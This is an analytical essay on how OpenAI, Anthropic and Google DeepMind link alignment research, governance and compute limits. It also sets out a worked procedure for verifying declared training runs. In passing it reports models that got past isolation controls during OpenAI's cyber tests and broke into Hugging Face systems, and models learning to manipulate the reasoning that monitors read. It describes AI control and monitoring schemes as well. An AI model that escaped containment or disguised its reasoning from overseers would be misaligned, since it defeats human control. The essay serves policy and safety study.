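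Readers can infer part of the missing link between governance and alignment. An agency that tests for compliance with safety standards needs standards, and the Superalignment team's validation methods would be obvious candidates. The May post also says that coordination should let developers maintain safety, which suggests that slower growth was meant to give researchers more time. The Superalignment announcement was a recruitment notice for engineers, so a design for an international agency would have been out of place there. Still, the two texts appeared within seven weeks of each other and both call for governance and alignment, and a government would most need to know how the two relate.

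The gap is most serious if alignment proves impossible or very slow. The obvious response would then be to stop, but the May post argues against stopping. It says that preventing the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits are so large, the cost falls every year and the number of developers keeps rising. It adds that prevention would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail, and concludes that "we have to get it right."

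These are fair objections to a permanent ban. They are weaker against a delay of a few years, which would need to bind only the few developers able to afford the largest runs. The post's own proposal for a yearly limit assumes that such an agreement is possible. But a delay only helps if the research eventually succeeds, and OpenAI's two documents offer no answer if it never does. In the footnote, OpenAI hopes that people will plan appropriately, but the governance post treats the most appropriate plan in that case, a permanent ban, as hardly feasible.

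### The end of the team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, after Sutskever and Leike both left. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised compute, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

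Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is one of the easier things to count, but people inside OpenAI could not agree on what the company's promise of compute required. Such a promise needs a stated base to measure against, a schedule, and someone allowed to check the records. A company's promise to limit its own training runs would need the same things.

### Learning from each model in turn

OpenAI kept the idea of using AI to align stronger AI after it disbanded the Superalignment team. *How we think about safety and alignment*, its 2025 statement of principles, says that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, though nobody has yet proved it. OpenAI has dropped the four-year deadline, and instead of a single leap to AGI it now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It believes the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from people's use of the current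 one.

OpenAI again treats compute as a resource for research, for example by using more of it to make a model reliable or to study its worst behaviour. It places governance under collective effort, which includes publishing its findings, working with government safety institutes and proposing "common sense rules of the road". If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, OpenAI would look for ways to reduce them. It might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had developed. All these measures apply to a model that OpenAI has already trained, and the statement doesn't limit how soon the company may train a more powerful one.

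MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that a decent chance of human extinction is a reason to wait until developers know how to build superintelligence without causing extinction. OpenAI holds that researchers can't learn this from theory alone. Who is right depends on whether lessons from today's models will still hold for much stronger ones, and OpenAI itself calls such lessons useful but not definitive.

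Even if the lessons carry over, people need time to learn them. If it takes a year to understand how a model behaves in the world, and a new one appears every four months, developers will always be three models behind. In a separate statement of principles, OpenAI writes that society and technology adapt to each other and that this "requires time". It expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to ensure that serious alignment problems are sufficiently solved. This connects alignment to outside governance, but only as a prediction. The company's public policy agenda, published in June (OpenAI, 2026), lists safety and "AI infrastructure and energy" under separate headings.

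### Conditions on training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, is more specific. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls Critical, the company must have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

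The trigger here is capability, not compute. Legal compute thresholds matter only in a separate compliance document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European AI Act. Competitors' actions matter more than these thresholds. In the revised framework, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's protections therefore depend partly on what its rivals do, as Anthropic's came to. A rule binding every developer would remove the reason for this exception.

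Alignment and training became more firmly linked in 2026, after a serious failure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

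OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers did smaller runs and gathered more evidence of alignment. The results of safety research were finally deciding how OpenAI used its compute. But the company did not say how much evidence would be enough, and it could lift the hold whenever it chose.

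According to the same post, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference that OpenAI monitors. The figure happens to match the old pledge, but the pledge was a share of a fixed quantity, whereas the compute needed for monitoring rises with the amount of activity monitored. Safety work that the company must do before a run can continue also has a stronger claim to its chips than research by a team that has to request them each quarter.

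In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, but for now OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI on 18 November 2026, groups the company's safeguards into stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring before wider internal use, and protection against misuse after release. 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, reported that OpenAI trains its models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures do give control over compute, but only over OpenAI's own chips, and the decision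 stays with OpenAI. None of the document's headings concerns outside regulators or the pace of the field.

Outsiders can now see more of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment and its monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could give a regulator the kind of evidence the 2023 footnote called for. But OpenAI arranged these assessments itself, and no rule requires its competitors to admit assessors.

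### Safety bars for everyone

OpenAI covered governance and alignment in separate documents in 2023, but its chief scientist has since connected them. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that confidence in safety has to constrain scaling. He wants to turn company policies such as the Preparedness Framework into safety bars that every developer must meet before continuing, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He writes that OpenAI will hold back its own scaling when necessary, but that this is not enough. Under such a rule, poor results in alignment research would automatically slow the whole field.

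The original plan is also far from complete. Ten months before Leike and Sutskever's deadline, Pachocki thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI mainly checks its models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. This method is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

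OpenAI still wants an automated researcher, but now with a broader job. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that such systems should advance "both deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. Pachocki defends combining the two by arguing that progress in alignment has usually come together with progress in AI generally. That may be right, but the system that is supposed to solve alignment will now also speed up the technology that needs aligning, which makes the timing problem in the 2023 plan explicit.

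Lehane says that if developers can't meet the safety bars without slowing the growth of capabilities, the safety bars should come first. He asks for mandatory national regulation and for international standards on when development should slow or stop. By the end of November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman were proposing limits on capability, as they had in May 2023.

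The part of that proposal about compute has not been revived with the rest. Pachocki calls growing computational power the main driver of progress, yet neither he nor Lehane suggests tracking or limiting it, and the regulation Lehane wants is based on capabilities. Testing capabilities requires a model that is at least partly trained, so a test can stop a developer from going further only after some of the training has taken place. An inspector who tracks chips and electricity can spot preparations for a very large training run before it starts.

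## Anthropic's recommended research directions, 2025: a list written for AI developers

In January 2025 Anthropic published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of problems that it wanted other researchers to take up. The list doesn't include tools for inspectors who track chips, although nobody has finished building the tools they need. The list's focus on technical research doesn't explain the omission, because much governance research is technical, and building these tools is work for engineers and computer scientists.

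### A tasting menu

Anthropic's Alignment Science team wrote the list to identify technical research that anyone could do today and that AI developers would find useful for making their future systems safe. Team members described problems they thought were important, and the team sorted them into categories. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and warns that it is not comprehensive. It includes many problems that the team had no capacity to work on.

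Two of the categories concern measuring capabilities and alignment. Models soon get top scores on capability tests, often long before they have much effect on the real world, so Anthropic wants tests that track those effects. Alignment tests mostly cover simple matters, such as whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. Anthropic would like to know whether a model has goals of its own and whether it ever hides them.

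Research on model cognition examines what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The model may give the answer because it is correct or because the user will like it. The model's written reasoning could help show which, but only if it matches the process that produced the answer.

AI control means surrounding a model with enough safeguards that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Scalable oversight means training models for tasks that people can't judge reliably. Anthropic compares such a model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and may learn to write what earns marks instead of what is true. In one line of research, a weak model supervises the training of a strong one, and researchers measure whether the strong model ends up better than the weak one.

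Work on adversarial robustness tries to make models withstand deliberate misuse. Anthropic also lists two problems that don't fit its other categories: making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and preventing failures in groups of AI agents, such as when several agents detect a problem but each leaves it to the others.

### Governance and compute in the list

Anthropic makes two remarks about governance, both in its discussion of capability tests. It thinks society needs experts to agree, based on good evidence, about the present and future effects of AI, but experts disagree even about what current systems can do. It also thinks that tests of whether models could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons should take place in secured laboratories, in coordination with governments. Both remarks are about gathering information, and Anthropic does not discuss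 what governments should do with that information.

The list contains nothing about chips, data centres, limits on compute or checking how somebody else trained a model. It does not mention compute even as an input to a forecast or a resource for research. It does use the words "governance" and "verify", but for other subjects. "Governance" appears in a heading and means rules for groups of AI agents. "Verify" appears in a passage about whether automated monitors would still work on real cases, and "prover-verifier games" are contests between AI systems.

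This is silence, in the terms introduced earlier, and Anthropic's only indication of whether governance is in scope is the word "technical" in the title. The silence matters less than it would in a plan, because Anthropic never claims that the listed research would be enough. Still, research started today helps only if it is finished before the systems it is meant for arrive. Anthropic expects AI to have "radically transformed" the world by the time the work matters, and, as in *Core views*, it takes the speed of progress as given.

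### Governance research for engineers

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) was published six months before Anthropic's list and is a much longer list. It defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. For data, compute, models and deployment, it lists problems such as how to assess each one, verify claims about it and keep it secure.

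Under compute, they ask whether a cloud company could tell a large training run from a climate simulation without reading the customer's data. They also ask whether a chip could prove its location, perhaps by how quickly it answers a network of trusted servers, and whether its casing could reveal tampering. A table in the paper matches problems to people's training, listing machine-learning theorists, cryptographers and hardware engineers for the section on verifying what chips have computed. Many of the researchers Anthropic was addressing could have done this work.

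The two lists also overlap. Reuel and colleagues include reliable tests of models, machine unlearning and the evaluation of groups of agents, and all three are closely related to topics on Anthropic's list. Anthropic's list leaves out their topics on compute, which are as technical as the rest.

The word "safety" in the title explains more. Reuel and colleagues separate their field from AI safety because it is "not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems". A method for counting a competitor's chips does not make any model safer, though it changes what companies and governments can agree to do about dangerous models. But the Alignment Science team says its purpose is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, and a competitor's careless training run could also cause a catastrophe.

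Timing may also have played a part. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes AI verification as a research agenda that has only recently emerged, and two of the three major works it cites for that agenda date from 2025. The basic idea is older, since *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how governments could use snapshots from chips, training records and checks on the chip supply to enforce rules on large training runs.

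### Checking a declared training run

Suppose two rival countries agree to cap training runs at 10²⁵ operations. A developer in one of them declares it has trained a model with 120 billion weights on 4.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the declared run needed about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the cap. An inspector from the other country wants to check this, but the developer doesn't want the inspector to leave with a copy of the model.

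The inspector can't repeat the whole run and compare the results. That would take as much compute as the original, and as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honestly conducted runs that start from different random weights produce different, equally valid models. But a few training steps repeated from the same starting weights and with the same data give almost the same result every time.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) brings together methods that would allow roughly the following procedure, illustrated here with invented numbers.

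1. **Fix the record.** During training the developer saves 1,000 snapshots of the weights, along with the code and the order of the data. It sends the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each item. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it will no longer match if the developer changes the record later.
2. **Repeat a sample.** The inspector picks 30 stretches between neighbouring snapshots at random and repeats the training in each. The result should closely match the next snapshot. If a tenth of the stretches were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), for 3% of the cost of the full run.
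3. **Look for forgeries.** A dishonest developer could join pieces of two different runs, so that only one stretch in 1,000 was false. The sample would miss it 97% of the time. The inspector therefore applies cheap tests to every stretch. The weights should never jump abruptly, for example, and each snapshot should show the best memory of the data that the model saw most recently.
4. **Account for the chips.** The declared run may be genuine and still be only part of what the chips did. If the site has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they reach 40% of that speed in practice, the run should have taken about ten days. Suppose power meters show that the chips were busy for thirty. The other twenty days would be enough to train the same model three times as long as declared, which would take it just over the cap.

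The second and third steps happen in a separate cluster that both sides have secured, which protects the developer's secrets. The inspector supplies and guards the chips, while the developer controls everything that leaves the building and releases little more than a pass or fail result.

The fourth step depends heavily on the 40% figure. Baker and colleagues report that programs achieve anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's top speed. A developer who claimed to have reached only 13% could explain all thirty days. Inspectors could guard against this by assuming that everyone runs their chips efficiently, but then an honest developer with inefficient software would appear to be hiding something. Detailed patterns of power use might distinguish the two cases, but researchers have not yet shown how well.

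Parts of the procedure already work on a small scale. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that keeps a signed log of every update to a model and repeats randomly chosen updates. With the system running, training a model with two billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The model in the example is sixty times larger. Liu and Sharma designed the system to make published research easier to trust rather than to police a treaty. Their fast version assumes that the developer can't tamper with disguised software running on the developer's own machines, which is a strong assumption when a government might be helping the developer.

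Reinforcement learning poses a harder problem because the model often produces its own training data as it learns. One of the best defences against forgery is to have the data arrive in a random order that the developer could not choose, but that order can't be fixed in advance for data that doesn't exist yet. The gap was modest when most compute went into learning from existing text, but it is now serious, since the training run that OpenAI kept on hold in August 2026 used reinforcement learning.

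All of this also applies only to chips the inspector knows about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements, five of which include some check on declared training. They think that as dangerous training runs come to need less compute, finding hidden chips will become infeasible before anything else does. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 advanced chips. The site in the example is therefore about the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

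*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals rely on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", and the example supports that judgment. One would expect this gap in an open research problem, and many problems on Anthropic's list are at a similar stage.

### Would it pass the team's own question?

The Alignment Science team wanted research that was technical, that people could do today, and that developers would find useful for making their future systems safe. Verification easily meets the first two conditions. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that nobody could secretly send out the results of undeclared work. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

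If "their future systems" means the models a company trains itself, checking compute claims fails the test of being useful to developers, because it doesn't make any model behave better. Its main users would be governments and competitors.

But a developer's safety decisions also depend on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic's promises to delay, for example, now depend on this. Checks on compute would give Anthropic some of the evidence it needs by showing which competitors had the chips for a highly capable model and how they had used those chips. The checks would not show whether a competitor's safeguards were effective.

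Some of the same methods help developers directly. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) check a model's outputs against its declared computation to catch thieves smuggling out its weights. Reuel and colleagues suggest that proof of having trained a stolen model could settle who owns it. According to Baker and colleagues, Anthropic took part in a pilot with the UK AI Security Institute that used secure chip features to run confidential safety tests.

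Verification therefore qualifies only if the question is read broadly, which seems closer to how the team read it. The team's first category begins with society's need for expert agreement about AI, which doesn't directly benefit any developer's models. If a benefit to society justifies recommending better tests, it could also have justified recommending better ways to check who trained which models.

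### One team's list

Anthropic could reasonably reply that leaving chip inspection off the list does not mean rejecting it. A single team wrote the list, which covers alignment problems, and said it was incomplete.

The team's later publications fit this reply. Anthropic's index of the Alignment Science blog has more than fifty entries from February 2025 to July 2026, and judging by their titles and summaries, none is about chips, limits on compute or verifying training runs. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* has "compute" in its title but concerns how models behave when they reason for longer. Many entries address problems from the list, including whether models write out their real reasoning and how groups of agents go wrong. The team describes its field as machine-learning research on steering and controlling powerful AI systems, and on understanding their risks.

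The nearest thing to outside verification is an exercise from August 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI, though competitors, tested the alignment of each other's models. Extending this to compute would require each company to disclose how many chips it had used and for what.

The omission therefore looks like a division of labour, not a judgment about governance. Because of the omission, a researcher who asks Anthropic's alignment team what to work on won't hear about verification, even if they have the right skills for it.

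*The Checklist* (2024), an earlier essay by Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety group at Anthropic, set its scope differently. It gave his personal best guess at what a company like Anthropic would have to accomplish. He warned that it was "disproportionately focused on technical research", but he also covered what Anthropic could not do alone. In his view, the company could help governments protect critical infrastructure or prepare for upheaval in the labour market, for example, but it had neither the expertise nor the legitimacy to settle such matters itself.

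The essay, like *Core views*, presents compute as a resource Anthropic needs enough of to stay near the frontier for the sake of its safety research.

Bowman thought the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't directly address was the lack of trusted outside organisations to judge developers' safety cases. He proposed testing Anthropic's scaling policy by asking whether it would still keep people safe if another company adopted it and put a sceptic about AI risk in charge. He found it hard to see how the policy could pass this test without outside judges.

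Bowman also wanted Anthropic to prepare for a pause of uncertain length, in case it could not make its models safe. During such a pause, the outside judges could assess any evidence a competitor showed them, but they would need checks on compute to learn about a secret training run. Neither Bowman nor the Alignment Science team included those checks in their lists.

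## Google DeepMind's approach, 2025: governance named as essential and ruled out of scope

Shah and colleagues are much more open about what they leave out than Anthropic's Alignment Science team was three months earlier. They write that governance may matter more than the technical work in their paper, explain why they don't cover it, and describe how some of their defences would fail without it.

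Google DeepMind considers its approach most similar to Anthropic's *Core views*, but puts more weight on monitoring and security. It differs from OpenAI over automated alignment research, which it regards as a way to speed up the work rather than as the main aim.

Shah and colleagues focus on severe harm, which they define as an incident large enough to significantly harm humanity. They think developers of most technologies should release a product in stages, watch for problems and then fix them. That approach fails when even one incident would be too many. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation. Human extinction is clearly a severe harm, while a self-driving car crash is not, because ordinary cars have fatal crashes all the time. Shah and colleagues want society, not Google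 DeepMind, to decide which cases in between count as severe. The plan therefore depends on a decision from outside the company to define the harms it is meant to prevent.

### Four areas of risk

The paper sorts risks mainly by who, if anyone, intends harm, because defending against a criminal differs from defending against an accident.

| Area | What happens | Example | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
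| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | It gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it knows they are wrong | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance | No |
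| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one person or system would not have prevented it | People gradually lose control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities | No |

"Knowingly" here covers whatever training has put into a system, even knowledge it can't express in words. Suppose a system tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral. The joke is a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral, but it would probably count as misalignment if the user had mentioned it, because the reason for the harm would then lie inside the system.

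Under this definition, misalignment is the area best suited to a company's own laboratory, because researchers can, in principle, find it by examining the model. For the other three areas, they also have to look at the circumstances in which people use the model.

The paper warns that its four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) overlap and don't cover everything. One case that seems to fall outside all four is a company or government deliberately using its own obedient AI system to seize power. This isn't misuse as the paper defines it, because the developer intends the harm. It isn't misalignment, because the system is doing as it was told, and it isn't a mistake or a structural risk, because the harm is intended. Few cases depend more on outside governance, since the people in charge of the safeguards are the ones doing the harm.

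### Why the paper covers only two of them

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering can handle them. Nobody is trying to defeat the precautions, and similar precautions have already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. They suggest four measures:

- Make the systems more capable, so that they make fewer errors.
- Keep them out of decisions with extreme stakes. American and Chinese leaders, for example, have affirmed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons.
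- Check each action with a separate safety system before it takes effect, as engineers did with an AI system that cooled data centres.
- Introduce systems in stages, as with self-driving cars.

They allow for two exceptions. An AI scientist might invent something dangerous without realising it, and armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy AI despite the risk. The military exception weakens the case for leaving mistakes out. Engineers may know how to prevent an accident, but a general who fears falling behind may not give them time to do so.

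The paper excludes structural risks because each needs its own approach, often including new norms or institutions that a developer can't create. Even deciding what would count as a solution may take a wide political discussion. This is a good reason to exclude most of the paper's examples, such as AI companions that displace human relationships or surveillance that helps dictators stay in power. An AI company has no special competence or authority to settle such matters.

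The reason applies less well to a race between AI developers. Such a race matches the definition in the table, since no company could end it just by changing its own behaviour. But the paper's list of structural risks doesn't include one, and its longer definition adds that structural harms develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. A race might leave only months, especially if AI systems begin to automate AI research, which the paper describes as plausible. Developers also have special knowledge of the race because they are taking part in it.

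### The defences against misuse and misalignment

To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind first tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. If it could, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, and may give only vetted users access to dangerous abilities. It also protects the weights, because a thief who has them can remove the refusals with a little further training. Testers then try to break these protections, with advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might make.

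The approach has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. Developers would use AI systems to help people judge the model's work, for example through debate between two copies of it, and would train it on situations where it is likely to fail. The second is AI control, in case the training fails. Developers would treat the model like an employee they don't trust, limit what it can access, and use a monitor that needs little compute to pass suspicious behaviour to a more capable one.

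The authors intend all this to support safety cases. For a weak model, the developer can argue that it couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. For a stronger one, the developer has to argue that monitors would catch the harmful action in time, or that training has produced the right goals. An argument based on a full understanding of the model's inner workings would be better, but the authors consider it far off.

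Nearly all of these are things that a developer does to its own models.

### What Shah and colleagues write about governance

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" discusses governance in four places. In the extended abstract, it calls technical solutions "only half of the picture" and asks for effective governance to complement them. It considers agreement on standards and good practice especially important because competition could otherwise push every company to lower its safety standards. In the introduction, it adds that a race can make one developer's restraint ineffective. In the section on structural risks, it leaves the solutions to politics and future work. In its discussion of limitations, it describes governance as "equally if not more important" than the technical approach.

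The introduction warns that premature rules can backfire, citing the deregulation of American airlines as a case where fewer rules brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. But the authors apply this warning mainly to ordinary risks, and they favour precaution for severe harm.

The extended abstract's request for governance is close to a parallel requirement, like OpenAI's 2023 sentence about new institutions. In the limitations, the authors go further and explain which defence fails if other companies don't act, which makes governance an external precondition.

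The paper goes no further because it describes Google DeepMind's approach, and governance issues "that require wider societal engagement" lie outside it. This explains why the paper doesn't design a regulator, but not why it omits how Google DeepMind would respond if other companies failed to act. The company could hold its model back, press governments to intervene or release the model anyway. Only Google DeepMind can make that choice, so it belongs in a description of the company's approach.

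### The unprotected developer

In the example given in the limitations, one developer protects its model and others don't, so an attacker can switch to a less secure system. The risk therefore falls meaningfully only if all frontier developers adopt the protections.

A hypothetical example shows how severe this problem could be. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, 100 criminals want help with an attack, and each company can install protections that stop 99 of every 100 attempts. If only four companies install them, all 100 criminals can still get help from the fifth, so the four have paid for protections that achieve nothing. If the fifth company installs them too, only about five criminals succeed, even if each of them tries every model.

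If each company has an independent 90% chance of adopting the protections, the chance that all five do is 59% (0.9⁵). With ten companies, it falls to 35%. For a 90% chance that all five adopt them, each would need a chance of about 98%.

Real companies don't decide independently, and governance is one way to make them act together. If governments had a 90% chance of passing a law that every developer obeyed, all five companies would have the protections 90% of the time. The law would be no more likely to pass than any single company would be to adopt the protections voluntarily, but the outcome wouldn't depend on five separate decisions.

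The example is harsher than reality in some respects. Attackers may not know which model is the weak one, and that model may be less capable than the rest. If the fifth company is a year behind the other four, people have that year to prepare. Limits on the fifth company's chips could lengthen the delay. But Shah and colleagues note that model weights are hard to secure once they are public, so one careless release could permanently end the delay.

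One of their defences, which they call societal readiness, would still work. It means using AI to strengthen society's own protections, for instance by quickly fixing weaknesses in the software that runs critical infrastructure. A power station with repaired software is better protected whichever model an attacker uses. But its operator has to install the repair, so this defence also depends on people outside Google DeepMind. It is also less promising against biological weapons, which are especially difficult to defend against.

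Efforts to prevent misalignment, by contrast, can partly succeed. A misaligned system can do harm wherever it runs, so each developer that aligns its own model removes one source of danger. If each of five systems had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 41%. If four of the five became perfectly safe, it would fall to 10%. That would be a large reduction, but it depends on the four careful companies being able to keep up with the careless one.

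### When caution costs time

Shah and colleagues cite Armstrong and colleagues (2016) and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) for the point that race dynamics can make unilateral caution ineffective. If one developer races ahead with no regard for safety, restraint by the others may not accomplish much.

The argument works because safety work takes time. The authors acknowledge that protections against misuse are often costly and can slow development. In a hypothetical case, two companies each need twelve months to build a very powerful system and three more for safety work. A system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with that work and a 20% chance without it, and whichever system arrives first decides the outcome.

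If both companies do the safety work, the risk is 2%. If only one does, its rival finishes three months earlier and the risk is 20%, the same as if neither had done it. So the careful company may also skip the work next time, particularly if it trusts itself more than its rival to control the result.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the first system decides everything. One company's caution has some value if later systems also matter, or if that company is more than three months ahead, because it can then do the safety work and still finish first. Anthropic's current promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows the latter logic.

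Every developer needs the protections because an attacker can switch to a model that lacks them, but some developers won't adopt them voluntarily because they are in a race. A rule that bound every developer would deal with both problems. Shah and colleagues instead hope their paper will help build agreement on standards.

### How far better alignment helps governance

Agreement on standards, like OpenAI's plan to share its safety results, would mainly help companies that already want to act safely. It could also reassure companies that hesitate because they aren't sure others will do the same, and it would give a future regulator something to enforce. If it raised each company's chance of adopting the protections from 90% to 95%, the chance that all five would adopt them would rise from 59% to 77%. That would be an improvement, but it would still leave nearly a one in four chance of an unprotected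 model.

Shah and colleagues also argue that alignment research makes new kinds of regulation possible. If developers can align a model to "arbitrary training targets", governments can require models to follow rules that nobody could write as exact code. A law might, for example, forbid models from helping anyone stalk a former partner. No programmer can list every request this covers, but a well-aligned model might recognise most of them. Without good alignment methods, a company couldn't comply with such a law even if it wanted to.

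This is a strong point about which rules are possible, but the rules would still have to be enforced. A government would have to find out who was training powerful models, test whether the models met the rules and stop developers whose models didn't. Alignment methods are little help in finding developers or stopping them.

Aligning a system to an arbitrary target is also dangerous, since the person who chooses the target may have bad aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that alignment can increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that faithfully carries out orders is more useful to a would-be dictator than one that ignores them. They think that alignment methods could in principle avoid this, but that many current ones plausibly make misuse easier. They have in mind systems that surpass people at virtually every mental task, while Shah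 and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind paper, assume systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults in a wide range of non-physical work. The problem should be milder at that lower level, though it doesn't disappear.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still see a need for alignment research, because misaligned systems could be catastrophic too, but they conclude that other measures have to accompany it, "especially good governance". So progress on the technical work that Google DeepMind's approach covers may make the governance it leaves out more urgent.

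### Google's later safety documents

Google DeepMind puts its defences against misuse into practice through the Frontier Safety Framework. The company's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the framework. The latest, version 3.1 from April 2026, refers readers to the 2025 paper for examples of safeguards.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) repeats the point about the unprotected developer and applies it more widely. Google writes that its protections would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." The framework recommends very strong security against theft for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost, and adds that the whole field must adopt this level of security.

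The framework also partly answers a question the 2025 paper left open about what Google would do if others didn't follow. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the protections on other companies' public models. If a similarly capable model has few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that level at least matches the security of comparable models.

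This makes sense for a single decision. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on Google's model will inconvenience honest users and stop few attacks. But the rule has a bad effect when several companies use it. In the example with five companies, there was a 33% chance that exactly one would fail to adopt the protections. Under a rule like Google's, the other four would then have a reason to relax theirs. The first company would then have little reason to improve, because its model would no longer be unusually dangerous. OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception, and Anthropic's had one before version 3.0.

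Google doesn't apply this reasoning everywhere. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it doesn't list what rivals do among the factors for judging safeguards in use, although the security comparison still applies. It also acknowledges that such models could increase structural risks, which the 2025 paper had set aside. Its response consists of protections on its own models. The framework requires adequate security before Google develops such a model further, but requires the other safeguards only when Google releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways.

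"Governance" in the framework mostly means Google's own review bodies, which decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The clearest link to governments is a provision on disclosure. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities, which could include test results and its plans for reducing the risk. This provision is more specific than the alarm in Anthropic's *Core views*, because it sets a condition for the warning and specifies what a government might receive. However, it does not commit Google to sharing the information, and the framework leaves the next step to the government.

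Google used one of the paper's defences on its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon. Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company announced on 30 September 2026 that it would withhold the model from the public for the time being. גינזבורג (2026), in *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, reported for the Israeli news site ynet that security experts and selected partners would get access first. The launch came two days after President Trump gathered the industry's leaders to sign a joint safety agreement.

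*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published in October by two contributors to the 2025 paper, presents Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse and loss of control in detail, and these correspond closely to the two areas that the 2025 paper covered. Google found that AI systems were automating some parts of AI research, but that people remained involved and the process as a whole had not sped up significantly.

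Restricting access to Argon gave defenders a chance to use it before attackers could. By the framework's reasoning, the value of that head start depended on how soon another company offered the same abilities with weaker safeguards.

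## Compute inside Google DeepMind's approach: a trend to forecast, not a quantity to limit

Google DeepMind's paper leaves governance to others, but it discusses compute at length. To plan their defences, Shah and colleagues need to know what sort of AI systems to expect and how soon, and they base much of that forecast on the growth of compute. They state five assumptions about how AGI will develop and refer to compute in arguing for each.

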